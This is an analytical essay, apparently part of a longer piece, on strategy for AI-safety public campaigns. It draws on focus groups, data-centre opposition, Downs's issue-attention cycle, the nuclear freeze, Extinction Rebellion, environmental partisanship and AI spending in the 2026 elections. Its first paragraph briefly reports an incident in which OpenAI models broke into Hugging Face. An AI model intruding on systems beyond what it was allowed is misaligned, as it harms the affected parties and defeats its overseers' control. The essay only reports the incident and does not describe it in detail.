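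The order of the argument may matter as well as its content. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in which people turned a dial as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The August script discussed jobs, data centres and children first, then described how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives now found catastrophe plausible too. The groups were small and the script had changed in other ways, so the incident may not be the only reason for the shift.

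The participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want government testing, incident reports or an emergency off switch can therefore skip the argument about extinction. The finding helps PauseAI less, because none of the six was a halt. A campaign that asks people to give up future improvements needs a reason strong enough to justify the sacrifice, and worries about jobs or water may not be one.

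### Aiming at future models

The simplest way to avoid a fight with users is not to campaign against the chatbots they already use. PauseAI wants nobody to build superintelligent systems until people know how to control them, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. After Three Mile Island, Americans similarly supported a moratorium on new reactors far more than closing the existing ones. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that most did not want companies to develop human-level AI until they could prove it safe. The institute campaigns for this policy, so the survey's wording deserves scrutiny, but the result fits the other polls.

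This approach has a weakness that the reactor moratorium did not. An existing power station works just as well if nobody builds another, whereas chatbot users have come to expect a better model every few months. Companies also pay for future models by selling current ones. They will tell users that a pause means a worse product, and campaigners should decide in advance how to reply. Engagious found that its participants did not believe many of the industry's grander promises about health and prosperity, so warning users that they will miss these benefits may be less persuasive than the companies think.

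### Aiming at one use

Campaigners can also target a use of AI that few people defend. The best example is AI companions for children, which could be banned without taking anything away from adults who use AI at work. After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, the chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, and two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

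Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over such harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which could later apply to catastrophic risks. Transformer notes that the climate movement similarly tied traffic pollution to long-term warming. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager who killed herself after seeing harmful material online. Her case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, a much broader law that the government later extended to AI chatbots.

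But concern for children's safety won't automatically lead politicians to regulate frontier AI. They may stop at parental controls, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit. Besides its law on companion chatbots, California passed one in 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This shows that a legislature can deal with both subjects at once, though it doesn't show that the first law caused the second. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, and Illinois requires annual outside audits. None of these laws stops a company from training a more capable model.

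### Aiming at the buildings

Data centres have produced the largest local opposition to AI. In March 2026 Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48 percent strongly, according to Dejan's *Invisible AI*. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power station. A chatbot is equally useful wherever its servers are, so people can oppose a nearby data centre and keep using the chatbot.

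Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted 142 groups in 24 states up to March 2025. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports more than 800 groups in 49 states in 2026. It also says that opponents stalled more than $156 billion of projects in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures ended a project. In New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office opposing a $165 billion data centre and won her primary in June.

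The dollar figures are less decisive than they sound because they count delayed projects along with cancelled ones. Of the first $64 billion that Data Center Watch recorded, $46 billion was for projects that were only delayed. The totals also use announced costs, which companies would have spread over many years.

Some cancelled projects reappear nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued a design that used less water on land outside the city. When Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn after residents objected, it said it would look for another in the region. The residents still kept the building out of their town, as they wanted, but moving a data centre does little for someone who wants to slow frontier AI.

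Delays can add up, however. Suppose a company has ten data centres and plans to open ten more of the same size in a year. If local campaigns hold up two of the new ones, it ends the year with 18 instead of 20, about two months behind its plan. A company racing its rivals would probably respond to the shortage by rationing its free users first and protecting the training of its next model. The campaign could therefore make the popular product worse before it slowed work on the dangerous one.

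The effect also depends on whether a company is short of chips or electricity. Losing a site matters little to a company with too few chips, because it can put them elsewhere. The loss is more serious if the site has a power connection and the company has chips waiting for electricity. Opposition in 49 states makes it harder to relocate within the United States, and in December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. But companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are already doing in Abu Dhabi, where residents have much less freedom to protest.

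The residents' aims also differ from those of people who fear superintelligence. Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. Companies can address these complaints without slowing down. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise its neighbours' bills. Companies can also point to AI's environmental benefits. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which reading about those benefits made people less supportive of regulating AI.

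An AI group that joins a data-centre campaign therefore needs a demand that serves both the residents and itself. It could ask councils, where the law allows, to approve a site only if the operator publishes the site's power and water use and whether frontier models are trained there. Residents would learn what they were living next to, and anyone who later had to verify a pause would know which buildings to inspect.

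## Keeping support across parties and over years

Opposition to data centres grew quickly, but support that grows quickly can also vanish before a government acts. Support for earlier movements fell when the public lost interest, or when one party adopted the issue and the other turned against it.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public interest fades comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reprints the passage that describes its five stages:

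1. The problem exists and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also feels confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored, while a newer issue takes its place.
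5. The issue stays in the background, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if it harmed only a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population), if its cause benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was no longer exciting to watch. He expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues, partly because pollution affects nearly everyone.

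Laws, agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually outlast the excitement. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's government set up to fight poverty. Congress replaced it in 1975 and Reagan abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, the office's programme for young children, still exists.

Downs relied on his impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

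That supports Downs's claim that issues leave something behind, though less strongly than the figure suggests. One of the five areas was defence, and its "before" period was the 1930s, when the United States had a small army. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but it is not among the five, and the data show no rise for it. Counting agencies doesn't show whether they achieved anything.

David Meyer, a sociologist who has studied anti-nuclear movements for decades, argues in *How to Save the World* that people stop protesting when governments appear able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it. He thinks fatigue alone doesn't explain why these movements fade. If supporters leave because they feel reassured, a campaign needs to have its next demand ready when the government makes its first concession, whereas bored supporters need to be shown something new.

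### How the nuclear freeze faded

The freeze fits Meyer's explanation better. Democrats gained 26 House seats in November 1982. Meyer (2026), in *Froze and reversed the arms race*, gives the freeze some of the credit, though unemployment above 10 percent probably mattered more. When the House passed its freeze resolution the following May, 218 Democrats and 60 Republicans voted for it.

By 1984 most of the Democrats running for president had endorsed the freeze, and many activists spent the year on election work. Reagan campaigned, in Meyer's phrase, as "a born-again arms controller" and won 49 states. In January 1985 the two superpowers agreed to new arms talks, which opened in March. Organisers of a 1986 peace march from Los Angeles to Washington hoped for 5,000 walkers, but only about 1,200 set out, and the organisation behind the march went bankrupt within weeks. In 1987 the freeze campaign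 merged with SANE, the older test-ban group.

The campaign had failed by its own standards. Meyer notes that military spending rose and NATO's new missiles arrived in Europe while the movement was shrinking. But Reagan had changed his language and agreed to negotiate. People who saw the Geneva talks on television in 1985 had less reason to march, even though neither side had yet given up any missiles.

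### How Extinction Rebellion faded

Extinction Rebellion's decline had more causes. Police made more than 1,800 arrests at its second big London protest, in October 2019, exceeding the total in April. But members also climbed onto a commuter train at Canning Town, in a poor part of east London, and angry passengers dragged them off. Many supporters thought it was absurd to stop an electric train. Five months later the pandemic made crowds illegal, and the group had to postpone its spring plans. When it resumed street protests in September 2020, police made over 600 arrests, and in late summer 2021 they made about 500. Arrests are a rough measure, since they depend on police tactics as well as turnout.

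On 1 January 2023 the group announced that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". It hoped to bring 100,000 people to Parliament that April. The 30,000 who came far outnumbered those who had blocked the bridges in 2019, but the government ignored the group's deadline for talks.

Extinction Rebellion had partly won in 2019, so some supporters may have felt that politicians were now dealing with the climate. Others were tired or had court cases to fight. Public boredom doesn't fully explain the group's decline, because concern about the environment fell early in the pandemic but reached a new high around the Glasgow climate talks of November 2021, when the group was already past its peak.

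A campaign can ask its lapsed members whether they left because they felt reassured or because they had given up, which is hard to tell from outside. If they think the government is handling the problem, the campaign has to show them what remains undone. If they think protest is useless, they probably need to see it achieve something, however small.

### How American environmentalism became partisan

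In 1990 more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the American government to spend more on the environment. Jeffrey Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, published by AI Impacts, shows that the gap between the parties had narrowed during the 1980s, under Reagan. Republican support then fell sharply while Democratic support stayed about the same. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 percentage points in 1997 and over 50 in 2021.

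Heninger argues that neither Republican support for small government nor a general rise in partisanship explains why Americans divide by party over the environment. Reagan supported the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. France and South Korea are about as divided overall as the United States, yet their left and right hardly differ on climate change. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven had no significant gap between left and right on the issue, and the American gap was nearly twice as large as the next largest.

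He instead blames the choices of particular people. Al Gore made climate change his cause in Congress, and environmentalists allied with him without seeking an equally prominent Republican. From 1989 fossil fuel companies organised against climate policy and found partners in conservative think tanks. President Clinton's 1993 energy tax was unpopular and full of exemptions, and it helped the Republicans win the House the following year. In 1997 Gore helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that placed no limits on developing countries' emissions, months after the Senate had unanimously rejected such terms. Surveys before and after the Kyoto debate found that overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart.

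The history is useful, but it doesn't show that environmentalists could have prevented the split. Heninger reaches his conclusion largely by ruling out alternatives, and he gives little evidence that any Republican was available to play Gore's role. Perhaps the split came in the 1990s because climate policy first threatened to cost oil and coal companies a lot of money then, so they needed a party to defend them. If so, AI campaigners can expect a similar split once a bill would seriously slow the AI companies, however carefully the campaigners have chosen their allies.

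### What partisanship cost

Partisanship did not make the environmental movement more successful. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* finds that most major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 were passed between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Some of this slowdown would have happened without partisanship, because Congress had already passed the basic laws.

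Policies that depend on one party also change when another party takes power. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. In 2022 the Democrats passed the largest climate spending law in American history with no Republican votes, and three years later the Republicans repealed much of it.

Agreement between parties may not last. Britain was one of the seven countries without a significant gap in 2021. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains the net-zero target their own government had set.

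AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* applies these lessons to AI. In it, Heninger mainly advises building relationships with politicians and think tanks in both parties, and continuing to do so after a gap between the parties begins to appear. He also warns against proposing flawed bills that lose and against taking positions on unrelated subjects. More people agree with a group about AI alone than about all of AI, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

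He also recommends local issues, because they divide people less neatly by party. In the freeze's first ballots, for example, people could vote for both Reagan and the freeze. Four years later, Mondale supported the freeze and Reagan opposed it, so freeze supporters who liked Reagan had to choose, and most voters chose Reagan.

### AI in the 2026 elections

Worry about AI is not yet a partisan issue in the United States. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents say AI is developing too fast. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes politicians of both parties becoming AI sceptics because of data centres. In November 2026 voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by an average margin of 49 points, or roughly three votes to one (Fortune, 2026).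 Measures like these tend to reach the ballot in places where opposition is already strong, so the results don't show that three quarters of Americans would vote the same way.

The groups that want regulation are less politically mixed than the voters. Irreplaceable's partners lean left. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action, a progressive group, told candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. On the right, organisations such as the Institute for Family Studies have campaigned for limits on AI, mostly to protect children. Separate groups are useful as long as they ask for the same thing, because a conservative senator can work with a conservative group without appearing to join the other side.

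Both sides of the AI industry also spent money in both parties. American super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million of AI money on contests for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic. By June the safety side had spent more than its opponents, nearly $28 million to their $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

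The two networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York that month. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out. The nomination therefore went to a supporter of regulation despite the industry's spending. An ally told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous.

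In the general election, Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive race. AI groups spent between $4 million and $5 million on her, depending on the count. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, after spending $74.7 million on the losers. This is weak evidence that AI money now hurts candidates, because more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported also lost, including some backed by the safety side, which suggests that the cause was a bad year for Republicans.

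A group's overall win rate is no better a guide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) shows how the main cryptocurrency network could advertise a 92 percent success rate. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Competitive races are the only useful test of whether AI money works, and there have been too few of them to tell.

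The election may still have made AI more partisan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress. If Democratic strategists believe that, they will want to keep the issue for themselves, and Republicans may start to see criticism of AI as criticism of their party. That would hurt campaigners even with a Democratic Congress, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

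### Will new models hold people's attention?

Some campaigners expect AI to escape Downs's cycle, because a more capable model comes out every few months and gives people something new to worry about. AI also differs from issues that fade in that its harm won't be limited to a small minority if it threatens most people's jobs.

People may just as easily get used to new models. Americans' concern jumped after the release of ChatGPT but was no higher in June 2026 than in 2023, although the models had improved greatly. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe, stood at four minutes to midnight when the freeze campaign took off. In 2026 it stands at 85 seconds, the closest ever, and Meyer observes that hardly anyone notices.

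AI seems able to provoke new kinds of complaint. Weigel describes anger at AI-powered cameras that read licence plates as an offshoot of the revolt against data centres. Downs noted that parts of an old issue can become attached to a new one, so AI may stay in the news for years while the particular complaint keeps changing. That would help a group with a broad agenda more than it would help PauseAI, whose main concern might get attention only occasionally.

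The first serious AI law could also reduce public attention, if Meyer is right. If Congress passed something like Amodei's plan for audits and waiting periods, many people would reasonably conclude that the government was now dealing with AI, and a campaign for a pause would draw fewer people to its next march.

### What movements secured in time

Attention rarely lasts, so it matters what a campaign obtains before that attention fades. The table lists some things that earlier movements helped create and what happened to them afterwards.

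| Period of high attention | What came out of it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | A civilian Atomic Energy Commission, FAS and the Bulletin | Congress split up the commission in 1974, but FAS and the Bulletin still exist |
| Nuclear tests, 1954–63 | An American arms control agency and the Partial Test Ban Treaty | The State Department absorbed the agency in 1999, but the treaty is still in force |
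| American environmentalism, around 1970 | The Environmental Protection Agency and the Clean Air Act | Both survive, but enforcement varies with the president |
| GM crops, 1996–2004 | European labelling rules and national bans | They still cover older GM crops, but many gene-edited plants will escape them |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Hundreds of local groups and Reagan's promise to negotiate | The groups shrank, but the talks led to the 1987 missile treaty after Gorbachev took power |
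| Extinction Rebellion, 2018–19 | The 2050 net-zero law | It is still in force, but the Conservatives want to repeal it |

Agencies and treaties have generally lasted longer than promises. An agency has staff who want to keep their jobs and who still know the subject when public interest returns. For example, when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, the government institute that tests AI models survived under a new name.

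An AI campaign with only a year or two of public attention might therefore do better to ask for a permanent inspectorate with its own budget than for a company's promise to slow down. The inspectorate couldn't halt anything at first, but if an accident revived public interest ten years later, its staff would already know which data centres to visit.
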